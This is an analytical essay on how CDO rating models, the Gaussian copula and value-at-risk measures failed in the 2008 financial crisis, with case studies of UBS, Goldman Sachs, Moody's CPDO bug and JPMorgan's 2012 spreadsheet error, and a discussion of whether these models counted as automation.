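Hull and White worked out how large a cushion a AAA tranche would need under less extreme assumptions. Each of their BBB tranches absorbs the losses between 4% and 5% of a mortgage pool, and lenders recover 75% of the value of a defaulted loan. Such a tranche starts to lose money when 16% of the loans default and has nothing left at 20%, the threshold in the first table. With ρ = 0.1, its chance of losing anything is 1.3% if p is 5%, which fits a BBB rating, but 14% if p is 10%. A CDO made of a hundred such tranches needs the following cushion below its AAA tranche, again with ρ = 0.1:

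| Expected default rate on the mortgages | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 16.1% | 36.2% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 89.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

In real deals the AAA tranche usually made up more than half of the CDO, so the cushion was usually below 50%. That was enough if 5% of borrowers defaulted and at least half of the correlation was local. If the expected default rate was 10%, it was enough only when the pools were almost independent of each other. Hull and White also tried a version with fatter tails, in which extreme values are more common than under the normal distribution, and with recoveries that fall as defaults rise. The required cushion was then at least 80% in every case they report.

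The original mortgage-backed securities do much better on the same test. Their AAA tranches typically had a cushion of 15% to 25%. Under the Gaussian copula, the required cushion is 6% with ρ = 0.1 and p = 5%, and about 17% with ρ = 0.3 and p = 10%. *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages* (Hull and White, 2010) concluded that these ratings were "not totally unreasonable" by the agencies' own criteria, whereas the AAA ratings on CDOs of BBB tranches could not be justified. The case for the original securities depends on the shape of the distribution, however. With fat tails and falling recoveries, the required cushion is 27% even at ρ = 0.1 and p = 5%, which is more than most deals had.

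The Gaussian copula itself is thus partly to blame for the flawed CDO ratings. Its normal distribution made them somewhat too generous, but the choice of correlation and the handover between the two groups did more damage. With a value of α near 1, the same formula would have left almost nothing to rate AAA.

### How a second layer magnifies a mistake

Even without the double counting, a CDO of tranches is far more sensitive to its inputs than an ordinary CDO. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half the face value of any that defaulted. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed the losses between 6% and 12%. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-layer CDO and sliced it at the same two points. With these inputs,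 the middle tranche of an original pool earned the lowest investment-grade rating, and the middle tranche of the second-layer CDO earned AAA.

They then changed one input at a time. When the default probability rose from 5% to 10%, the expected payoff fell by 8% for the original middle tranche and by 50% for the second-layer middle tranche, whose rating fell below the lowest grade on the scale. An increase to 7.5% would have caused only a small downgrade of the underlying bonds, but it lowered the second-layer tranche from AAA to the BBB range. The senior tranche of the second-layer CDO stayed AAA at a default probability of 10% but fell to the B range, well into junk, at 12.5%. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff of the second-layer middle tranche by 25%.

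These correlation figures are not on the same scale as ρ in Vasicek's formula. With ρ = 0.2, the formula would give the original middle tranche about a 9% chance of loss, whereas Coval and colleagues report 2%. They assumed throughout that defaults in different pools were independent, which is the most favourable assumption for a CDO of tranches. The ratings still collapsed, because an error in the default probability affects all 40 pools at once and diversification cannot remove it.

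### Where the wrong inputs came from

The agencies estimated default probabilities from past defaults, but subprime securities dated only from the 1990s. MacKenzie and Spears note that the securities' record covered almost continuously rising house prices and one relatively mild recession. Between 1999 and 2006, about 5% or fewer of subprime borrowers had defaulted. Owners are much less likely to default while the value of their home is rising, and an index of house prices in ten large cities rose from 100 in January 2000 to more than 225 by the middle of 2006.

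The one-factor model shows how misleading such a record can be. Suppose the true values are p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, but M never falls below 0 during the years on record. An analyst will then never see a default share above 2.5%, and will likely set p at half its true value or less. The analyst will probably underestimate the correlation too, since the years in which borrowers default together are missing from the data. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, argue that when quantitative models in economics fail, it is nearly always because people used methods that did not suit the kind of uncertainty they faced. A nationwide fall in house prices, with no precedent in the data, seems a fair example.

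Some people at the agencies could describe the weakness when asked. Coval and colleagues quote an account by Robert Rodriguez, chief executive of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, of a March 2007 conference call in which the firm's staff asked Fitch what drove its model for subprime securities. Fitch answered that the main drivers were borrowers' credit scores and house prices that kept rising at a low or middling single-digit rate, as they had for 50 years. It said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% a year, when the harm might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This was the mortgage group's model, so the problem existed before the CDO group entered any correlations.

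Ratings also went wrong for other reasons. In May 2008 Moody's admitted that a bug in one of its models had led it to wrongly give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products. This is about as clear a case of automation error as the crisis offers, though a small one by the standards of 2008. There is also evidence that people made the results worse. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. Fraud was a further problem in mortgage data. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit Models and the Crisis*, mention a large pool whose documents listed more than 2% of the properties as of unknown type.

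### How the ratings held up

A AAA rating was supposed to mean roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of default over five years. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the ABS CDO tranches it had rated, including 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. Coval and colleagues mention 30 AAA tranches of ABS CDOs that Merrill Lynch, one of the largest makers of these products, underwrote in 2007. By the summer of 2008, the agencies had cut 27 of them to junk. The downgrades were also unusually steep. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007. In 500 cases the tranche fell by more than ten notches, which is enough to take a AAA security below investment grade. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had once been AAA.

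Market prices supported the downgrades. This evidence matters because a downgrade is only a change of opinion, and an agency that has just been embarrassed may downgrade too far. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008, by which time their average rating had dropped to CCC. Panic and a lack of buyers may have pushed prices below what the securities would eventually pay, but a price of 5 cents left little hope for CDOs made of such tranches. The securities had also fallen together, as they would if α were close to 1.

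### What the critics had published

Many specialists knew before the crisis that the Gaussian copula was a crude model. Brigo and colleagues wrote partly to defend their profession against the charge of naivety. In 2006 they had published a report warning about how traders used the model. That same year, Merrill Lynch hosted a London conference called "Credit Correlation: Life after Copulas", which became a book in 2007.

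Their main complaint was that traders oversimplified the correlations between companies. A standard CDO of corporate debt referred to 125 companies, which make 7,750 pairs, and each pair could have its own correlation. Traders replaced all of these with a single number, chosen so that the model matched the market price of a tranche. But a different tranche of the same pool required a different number, so traders were using incompatible accounts of how the same 125 companies might default. The version that became standard used two correlations for a single tranche. For example, it treated the slice of losses between 3% and 6% as the slice from 0 to 6% minus the slice from 0 to 3%, with a separate correlation for each. This occasionally produced negative losses, which are impossible.

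Interviews from before the crisis support this account. MacKenzie and Spears spoke to eight quants, the finance industry's mathematical modellers, before the summer of 2007. Five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of those five were critical, including three who had helped develop it. One called it "fundamentally flawed". They still kept using it, for reasons that had much to do with how banks booked profits and paid bonuses.

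These warnings were mostly about using the model to price and hedge CDOs of corporate debt, where quants could compare its results with daily market prices. Few of them worked on mortgage CDOs. Brigo and colleagues say that for mortgage products the problem lay in the data rather than in the models. The 2006 literature therefore doesn't show that experts had recognized the AAA ratings on ABS CDOs as unreliable.

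Technical critics of CDO Evaluator missed the mortgage problem too. They objected to the correlation of zero that Standard & Poor's assumed between companies in different industries. (The agency allowed for recessions separately, by raising the default probabilities when it tested for a high rating.) As far as MacKenzie could establish, nobody clearly foresaw the effect of assuming a correlation of 0.3 between securities in the same sector. The analyst Mark Adelson probably came closest, arguing in 2003 that the usual methods understated correlation, for mortgage securities as well as for CDOs, and ignored its tendency to rise in a downturn. But the range Adelson gave for cases of higher correlation was 0.25 to 0.4, which includes the 0.3 that Standard & Poor's had chosen.

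## How value-at-risk works, and what it missed

Banks kept many AAA tranches on their own books, and they measured the risk of what they held with value-at-risk, or VaR. O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, a Federal Reserve study of five large US banks, define the 99% one-day VaR, which losses should exceed on only 1% of days, as

VaR = F⁻¹(0.01)

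F(x) is the probability that the portfolio's result over the next day is x or worse, so there is a 1% chance that the result is F⁻¹(0.01) or worse. This value is normally negative, and banks quote it as a positive loss. Nobody knows F, so each bank has to estimate it.

Three of the five banks used historical simulation. Suppose a bank holds $200 million of shares and $300 million of bonds. It takes the price changes on each of the past 500 trading days, works out what they would do to today's holdings and ranks the 500 results. The six worst might look like this:

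| Rank | Change in share prices | Change in bond prices | Loss on today's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5% | −0.2% | $7.6 million |
| 2 | −3.0% | 0.0% | $6.0 million |
| 3 | −2.4% | −0.3% | $5.7 million |
| 4 | −2.9% | +0.2% | $5.2 million |
| 5 | −2.0% | −0.3% | $4.9 million |
| 6 | −2.6% | +0.2% | $4.6 million |

The VaR is the fifth-worst loss, $4.9 million, because five is 1% of 500. A large bank does the same with several thousand interest rates, exchange rates and other prices. The five banks used between one and five years of data, about three on average.

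Only some versions of VaR rely on the bell curve, though critics often accuse VaR in general of doing so. Historical simulation instead assumes that tomorrow's price changes will resemble those of some day in the window of past data.

### What the number leaves out

If the worst loss in the table were $76 million instead of $7.6 million, the VaR would still be $4.9 million, because it depends only on the fifth-worst day. The average of the five worst losses, called the expected shortfall or conditional VaR, would rise from $5.9 million to $19.6 million.

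A position that loses money rarely enough may have a VaR of zero. Suppose a bank sells insurance that earns a small premium on most days and costs $1 billion on one day in 200. The chance of a loss on any day is 0.5%, so the 99% VaR is zero. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) compares buying the top tranches of subprime CDOs to selling this kind of insurance. The tranches' prices hardly moved while house prices rose, but dropped sharply when house prices fell.

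Historical simulation also can't produce a loss larger than the worst one in its window. Jorion notes that the daily volatility of US shares, meaning the standard deviation of their daily changes, averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. If changes are normally distributed, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times 0.7%, or about 1.6% of the portfolio. If volatility doubles and the VaR stays the same, losses will exceed it on about 12% of trading days, or 31 days a year instead of two or three, even if no single day's loss is catastrophic.

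VaR adjusts slowly when losses grow. Suppose the bank in the example starts losing $20 million a day. After the first day, the old fourth-worst loss becomes the fifth-worst in the window, so the VaR rises from $4.9 million to $5.2 million. It rises to $5.7 million, $6.0 million and $7.6 million over the next three days, and reaches $20 million only after the fifth. With three years of data, it would take eight days. This assumes that the bank adds each day's prices to its data immediately, but the banks in the Federal Reserve study were on average about a month behind.

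VaR also leaves out liquidity, or how easily the bank can sell its holdings. It applies past price changes to those holdings but doesn't account for how far the bank's own sales would push prices down, or what happens if several banks sell at once to stay within their VaR limits. The staff who managed the cash reserves of UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, had put some of the money into AAA asset-backed securities, assuming they could sell these within a month at an acceptable price. They could not, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on its reserves, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

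### How often losses exceeded VaR

Risk managers test a VaR model by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss is larger than the VaR. In a year of about 250 trading days, a correct 99% VaR should have two or three exceptions and a correct 95% VaR about 13. Jorion collected the counts that five banks reported:

| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions in 2006 | Exceptions in 2007 | Of these, in the third quarter |
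|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0 | 29 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A correct 99% VaR produces far fewer exceptions than a correct 95% VaR, so counts at the two levels are not directly comparable. In a quarter of 63 trading days, if exceptions are independent, a correct 95% VaR has about a 1 in 900 chance of ten or more exceptions, as at Bear Stearns. For a correct 99% VaR, the chance of seven or more is about 1 in 300,000, and the chance of 16 or more is about 2 in a billion billion. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), a report in the trade magazine *Risk*, Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse announced that it would build higher correlations into its models.

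The same report says that UBS's exceptions were its first since 1998. A correct 99% VaR would have had about 21 exceptions in the eight and a half years between, and the chance of having none is roughly one in two billion. So UBS's VaR was almost certainly too high for most of a decade before it was too low.

In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran found much the same in daily data from seven large international banks. The banks consistently overstated their VaR before and after the crisis. During the crisis, some still overstated it, while others had too many exceptions, clustered together.

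O'Brien and Szerszeń also compared daily VaRs with daily trading results at five banks, and dated the start of the crisis to June 2007. Before then, losses almost never exceeded VaR at most of the banks, and the average VaR was roughly twice what it should have been. One reason is that the trading results included fees and interest income, which offset losses, while the VaR covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), a later version of the study, found that VaR was too high again after the crisis.

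Over the whole period of the 2014 study, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. A supervisor who only counted exceptions over those years would have passed most of the models, although nearly all the exceptions occurred during the crisis. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) makes the general point that tests based only on counts cannot detect clustering. Clustering matters because several large losses in a row can use up a bank's capital before it can raise more.

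Both groups of researchers also tried GARCH models, which update their estimate of volatility every day and give the most weight to recent days. These performed better than the banks' own VaRs, and Tran and Tran blame the banks for choosing unsuitable models. In the Federal Reserve study, the GARCH models still had too many exceptions during the crisis, but the exceptions no longer clustered. A better model would have helped once losses began. It probably would not have signaled the danger beforehand, because the researchers fitted these models to the banks' past trading results, which don't show the risk of a CDO tranche that has not yet lost money.

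Some banks acted on the exceptions. In December 2006, Goldman Sachs noticed that its mortgage desk had lost more than its VaR for several days in a row, investigated and cut its exposure. Jorion credits this with sparing Goldman much of what its rivals suffered in the summer of 2007. Goldman also ended that year with fewer exceptions than would be expected from a correct model, so the failure wasn't universal.

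### The $50 billion missing from UBS's risk reports

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. In April 2008 it published a report to its shareholders on the causes, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then the country's bank regulator, confirmed the report's conclusions after its own investigation.

UBS's largest source of loss was its holding of super senior tranches, which rank above even the other AAA tranches of the same CDO. UBS's CDO desk put CDOs together and sold the lower tranches to investors. The super senior tranches paid too little interest to attract many buyers, so the desk kept them. UBS could borrow cheaply enough to earn a small margin on them, but that was only worthwhile on a very large holding. UBS held $50 billion of these tranches when the crisis began, and it lost $21.7 billion on them.

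Staff at UBS regarded the tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added little or nothing to the bank's VaR. This was largely because UBS used the yields on ordinary AAA corporate bonds to estimate how the value of its AAA tranches might change. Jorion calls this "an act of blind faith in the credit rating". UBS's VaR model took that rating as given, so any mistake in the rating, such as assuming too low a default correlation, carried over into the VaR.

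Hedging, or buying protection against losses, made the positions look even safer. Jorion notes that most banks' systems used the same data for a bond and for the credit default swap that insured it. In a historical simulation, gains on one cancel losses on the other on each of the 500 days. The VaR of the pair is zero, whether the bank holds $1 billion or $50 billion.

UBS's reports to senior managers left out positions that it considered fully hedged, including some whose protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. On a $1 billion holding, that protection would cover at most $40 million. UBS lost about 43% of the amount it had held in super senior tranches, or $430 million for every $1 billion.

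Because the tranches had so little VaR, they did not appear in key internal risk reports, and the VaR limits did little to restrain the desk. Most business lines had no separate limit on the face value of their holdings. The tranches also required little capital, in line with international practice. UBS added to them in the first half of 2007, although its managers could see that the US housing market was weakening. An internal paper from late May 2007 still forecast strong growth in the securitization business and said it would require much higher VaR limits. The bank did not understand the extent of its exposure until August.

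UBS's other checks shared the same weakness. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news summary of the shareholder report, says the bank based both its VaR and its stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, on five years of fairly good growth. The Commission adds that UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Its internal auditors had pointed out that the lower tranches protecting a AAA CDO tranche could disappear quite suddenly. A committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

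The Commission found no evidence that the risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. It cited strategy, cheap internal funding and poor follow-up along with the risk measures, and didn't blame any one factor. But the bank's directors wanted to take little risk, and it's hard to see how the bank could have built up so large a position without their noticing if the VaR hadn't been near zero.

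### Goldman Sachs's 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained heavy losses at one of the firm's funds by saying that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The fund used computer programs to bet on some shares and against others, and it had borrowed six times the money its investors had put in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall St. humbled by hedge funds*. Goldman Sachs (2007) said in a statement that many such funds were under pressure because they held overlapping trades while volatility and correlations were rising. The fund did not trade mortgages, although people often quote Viniar's remark as a comment on mortgage risk.

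*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare a 25-standard-deviation loss would be if daily results followed a normal distribution. A loss of two standard deviations or more should happen about once in 44 trading days, and one of five standard deviations once in nearly 14,000 years. For 25 standard deviations, the expected wait for a single day is 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, and Viniar was describing several such days. Commentators at the time had suggested once in 100,000 years. The paper compares the odds of one such loss to those of winning the UK lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

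In a footnote, they dismiss the objection that real losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, saying that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. They dismiss it too quickly, because fat tails can move the decimal point much further than that. The table compares their figures with those for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, scaled to have the same standard deviation.

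| Size of loss | Expected wait, normal distribution | Expected wait, fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 13,932 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 standard deviations | 5.2 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | about 295 years |

Even a rate of one such day in 295 years does not explain several in a row, unless turbulent days cluster. The standard deviation may also have been wrong. If an analyst estimates it from a calm period and the true value then rises fivefold, a move measured as 25 standard deviations is really a move of five standard deviations.

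Either way, Viniar's figure is much stronger evidence that the model was wrong than that Goldman was unlucky. The former trader Nassim Taleb uses Bayes' rule to make this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), about partners in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management who called its collapse in 1998 a ten-standard-deviation event. A loss of 25 standard deviations is more than 10¹³² times as likely under the fat-tailed curve in the table as under the normal one, so even someone who had put the odds at a million to one in favour of the normal distribution should abandon it after a single such day.

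### Whether VaR was ever meant to cover the worst

In September 2009 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing on VaR, which the committee's announcement described as widely viewed as a key factor in the extreme risk-taking before the crisis (*Subcommittee Examines the Role of Risk Modeling*, 2009). Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, had already defended it that April. He argued that people are wrong to treat VaR as the worst possible loss, since a correct VaR should be exceeded with some regularity. A bank can also measure its risks perfectly, choose to take a lot of risk and then be unlucky, so a large loss does not prove that the measurement was wrong.

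The definition of VaR is easy to misread. *Against Value-at-Risk* (Taleb, 1997), a reply to Jorion from a decade before the crisis, quotes his description of VaR as the "expected maximum loss (or worst loss)" within a given confidence interval. A busy director may miss the qualification about the confidence interval, though a statistician would notice it. Taleb predicted that bankers would use VaR as an alibi, to show that they had been diligent and could not have foreseen their losses.

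Bank regulators allowed for losses larger than VaR. Under the international rules of 1996, a bank's capital for trading risk depended on its ten-day 99% VaR. As *Forecasting Value-at-Risk with Time-Varying Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis* (2012) explains, the requirement was the larger of the latest VaR and a multiple of its average over the previous 60 trading days, plus an amount for credit risk. The multiplier was at least 3, and banks could calculate ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten. For the portfolio of shares and bonds above, with a one-day VaR of $4.9 million, this gives about $46 million, six times the worst loss in the window. That seems a sensible margin, since losses are expected to exceed VaR sometimes.

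But multiplying a VaR close to zero by three, or by thirty, still gives a capital requirement close to zero. The penalty for exceptions had the same flaw. The multiplier rose with the number of exceptions over 250 days, regardless of the size of the losses, and reached its maximum of 4 at ten exceptions, so even the worst record raised the requirement by only a third.

A VaR limit determines which positions a desk can add to, and a position with no VaR can grow indefinitely unless something else stops it. A limit of $50 million does not cap the desk's losses at $50 million, and Jorion is right that nobody should read it that way. For reasons like this, Jorion recommends stress tests and monitoring concentrated holdings. UBS's stress tests were too mild, and it did not monitor its total holdings of these tranches across the firm.

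American Banker's *Don't Blame Crisis on Risk Models*, an opinion piece written after the hearing, argues that an analysis cannot fully represent risk if it leaves out risky positions. At UBS, however, the super senior tranches were left out of the reports because the bank's risk measures rated them as nearly riskless. Jorion's defence doesn't cover this case either. It explains why a correct 99% VaR doesn't measure how large losses can be on the worst 1% of days, but UBS's VaR was wrong even as a 99% figure. Jorion accepts this, and concludes from the 29 exceptions that the bank's risk management system was flawed.

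Regulators have since replaced VaR with expected shortfall in the international capital rules for trading. Expected shortfall reflects the size of the worst losses in the data, but it cannot account for a crash that is not in the data. When O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from their banks' trading results, it understated the average size of the extreme losses during the crisis. Many banks no longer use their own models for these rules. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS has opted for the regulators' standard formula. In *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), risk managers say they expect softer rules to bring only a few banks back to using their own models.

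## Whether the models were automation

The argument from 2008 assumes that the risk models were automation. The fact that they ran on computers does little to show this, because a program can do a small part of a job or all of it.

Definitions of automation differ on how much of the work a system must do. *Automation*, a chapter in a textbook on human-computer interaction, quotes a broad definition, under which a system counts if it does, partly or fully, something that a person did or conceivably could do. A narrower definition in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, requires "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human formerly carried out. CDO Evaluator, Standard & Poor's rating program, easily meets the broad definition. Whether it meets the narrower one depends on which function is meant. The program simulated losses without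 help, but people entered the securities and issued the rating.

### Four jobs a program can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. PetroWiki, an engineering reference site, lists its four types of automation as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The framework allows for a single system that is highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another, as the financial systems of the 2000s were.

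| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO Evaluator at the rating agency | Mostly people | Program | People, starting from the program's output | People |
| Gaussian copula on a trading desk | Programs and people | Program | Traders, subject to risk controllers | Traders |
| VaR with a trading limit | Mostly programs | Program | A fixed limit, which managers could change | Traders |
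| Automated mortgage underwriting | Programs, plus what borrowers and brokers reported | Program | Program for clear approvals, people for the rest | Lender's staff |

In all four cases the program did most of the analysis while people took most of the actions. The mortgage software came closest to making decisions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced underwriting programs in 1995. A lender entered an application, and the program combined it with the borrower's credit record and returned either an approval or a referral to a human underwriter. Many subprime lenders had their own systems. By 1997 credit scoring was common enough that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how to examine it.

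This describes what the software could do, not how often lenders followed it. The lenders also chose the cut-offs and could loosen them. MacKenzie cites three studies, each using a different method, that found lenders screened applicants less carefully when they could sell the loans on. The software also depended on the figures people entered. Investors paid a premium for loans without income verification, because those borrowers were less likely to repay early, so for many loans nobody had checked the borrower's income, one of the most important figures. The mortgage software was probably the most automated part of the chain, but it is weak evidence that a machine's error caused the bad lending.

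### Who relied on the programs

The case for calling the models automation is stronger further along the chain, where they replaced human scrutiny. The traditional buyers of BBB tranches did a good deal of their own checking. Investors told MacKenzie that they used to ask for the "loan tapes", the electronic records of the individual mortgages. As late as 2001 to 2003, they might have a week to study them, and they could demand that the bank change the pool if they disliked what they found. This checking was independent of the rating agencies, though it wasn't purely human judgment, because some investors had built their own models of mortgage default.

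By 2005 or 2006 those buyers had almost disappeared, and CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB subprime tranches. CDO managers often had less than a day to review the loan tapes. Some still tried to avoid the worst lenders, but they had to buy something to earn their fees.

People planning a CDO could leave the question of correlation to the rating agencies. They could download CDO Evaluator, or the other agencies' equivalents, and check whether the deal would get a large enough AAA tranche. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the firm had no model of its own.

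Some bankers also automated part of the next stage. Two of their interviewees had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool of securities that could still produce large AAA tranches, and a third worked for a firm that sold such software to investment banks. In these deals, people set the goal, one program picked the securities, and another tested the selection.

Ratings then restricted what many investors could buy. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of US fund managers and 78% of European ones could not buy anything below a minimum rating. But these limits never obliged them to buy a particular AAA tranche.

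Trading desks, which used the copula mostly for corporate debt, found it hard to use any other model. Each month, a service called Totem sent the desks made-up CDOs to price and returned the other desks' prices without names. A desk whose prices were too far from the average got nothing back. Accountants and risk controllers used the results to check the traders, so a trader with a better model would have looked wrong. JPMorgan's staff had developed the version that became standard, but even JPMorgan adopted it internally only about a year later, because everyone else had.

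### What people still decided

However, people made most of the choices that mattered, including the correlation of 0.3 and the default probabilities. CDO Evaluator could process a wrong probability perfectly and still produce a worthless answer. As of June 2006, it gave a BBB asset-backed security a 0.488% chance of default within three years, but by July 2009, 56.1% of the subprime securities issued with that rating between 2005 and 2007 had defaulted.

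People also chose what to run the software on. For CDO-squareds, made from tranches of corporate CDOs, the agencies merged the underlying pools of corporate debt and analysed them together. For ABS CDOs they did not merge the pools of mortgages, because another group handled mortgages. In about 2006 some CDO specialists at one agency tried a rough version out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's simple copula to the mortgages themselves and worked out the correlation between the BBB tranches, which came to about 0.8. But these specialists weren't responsible for rating ABS CDOs, and they never wrote the result up. So the same family of models, applied one level down, pointed to the problem. (Computers did play some part in the omission, since MacKenzie's interviewees thought a full loan-by-loan analysis would have been too slow to be practical.)

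People could also overrule the models' output. At the agency Griffin and Tang studied, human review seems to have made the ratings less accurate, though it is supposed to be the safeguard in a partly automated system.

I don't think these points mean the models weren't automation, because the same points apply to almost any automated system. A thermostat is automatic even though someone sets the temperature and can switch the heating off.

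A bigger problem for the premise is that the error did not require a computer. The figure of 0.3 roughly reproduced an older rule of thumb, so analysts applying that rule to ABS CDOs by hand might well have made a similar mistake. The software added speed and reach, since a banker anywhere could test a deal before taking it to the agency. Issuance of ABS CDOs grew from a little over $20 billion in 2001, the year Standard & Poor's released the program, to $307.7 billion in 2006. The program was hardly the only reason, since investors had just lost money on CDOs of corporate debt and mortgage securities had a much better record.

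### A bug at Moody's

A program can be wrong because of a coding error, which means it does not do what its designers specified. It can also do exactly what they specified and still be wrong because they made a false assumption about the world, such as the correlation of 0.3. Comparing two programs that are meant to do the same thing may expose a coding error in one of them, but it will not expose a false assumption they share.

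Moody's made both kinds of mistake with the constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO. A CPDO borrowed from investors, typically for ten years, and sold insurance against default by large companies. The first one promised investors two percentage points a year more than the benchmark interest rate and could insure up to 15 times as much debt as it held in cash. When a CPDO lost money, it sold more insurance to win the money back. If its assets fell to about 10% of the original investment, it closed and investors got whatever remained.

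Moody's built a model for these notes in 2006 and gave Aaa, its version of AAA, to the first ones it rated. In January 2007 an investment bank's model gave different results, and a Moody's analyst in New York looked into the difference and found a coding error. According to the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, the error had raised the model's output for eleven CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 notches. Their notes had a face value of just under $1 billion, so the "billions" often cited for this bug look too high.

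Moody's corrected the code on 12 February 2007 but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee wrote in an email that they should minimize the effect on ratings rather than allow even "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrading the notes, partly to protect the firm's reputation. When Moody's began downgrading them in January 2008, it cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the bug that May. Moody's shares fell by more than 13% the next day, as Siew reported for Reuters in *Moody's stock suffers record plunge on rating error*. The firm later dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether US law applied to a committee that had met in Europe.

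The bug itself probably did little damage. Standard & Poor's had also given the first CPDO a AAA rating, and nobody has reported a significant bug in its model. Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, tested whether the agencies' models could have produced the market conditions that ruined CPDOs. They ran the Standard & Poor's model 10 million times, starting from March 2007, when insuring the companies' debt cost about 0.32% a year. The simulated cost never rose above 1.02% within a year, but the actual cost reached 1.45% by February 2008.

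Gordy and Willemann also ran Moody's model 20 million times. They could not be sure what Moody's had changed when it fixed the bug, so they tried several versions. The costs for the three rating grades they tested never all reached their late 2007 levels at once in any version, let alone their 2008 levels. Yet the late 2007 levels were roughly comparable to those of 2002, so the models had failed to allow for something that had happened only five years earlier. Gordy and Willemann concluded that the bugs "did not play a fundamental role" in the failure of the ratings.

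In March 2007, a month after Moody's had corrected the code, UBS arranged the CPDO that would be the first to default. Moody's rated it Aaa, and it failed that November. According to the *Financial Times*, Moody's had made two other changes along with the correction that offset its effect on ratings. Even if every note affected by the bug had become worthless, investors would have lost less than $1 billion, and the false assumptions would have caused most of that loss even without the bug.

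### A spreadsheet at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's VaR error happened in 2012, after the crisis, but it shows how a small mistake can loosen a risk limit. That January, a unit of the bank with a huge position in credit default swaps exceeded its VaR limit. The bank approved a new VaR model at the end of the month, and the unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

The bank's own task force reported a year later that staff had run the new model on a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the formula halved every change it calculated. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, it gave about 9% instead of about 18%.

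The task force thought that this had lowered the VaR but could not determine by how much. The unit went on to lose about $6.2 billion. The bank returned to its old model in May 2012, and regulators in the US and Britain later fined it about $1 billion in total. The whole loss can't be blamed on the spreadsheet, because traders built the position and the unit had been keen to get the new model approved while it was over its limit. The automation was also rather primitive, with people copying numbers from one sheet to the next, though removing that manual step would not have fixed the formula.

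### Where bank regulators draw the line

US bank regulators decide which calculations need special oversight. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it.

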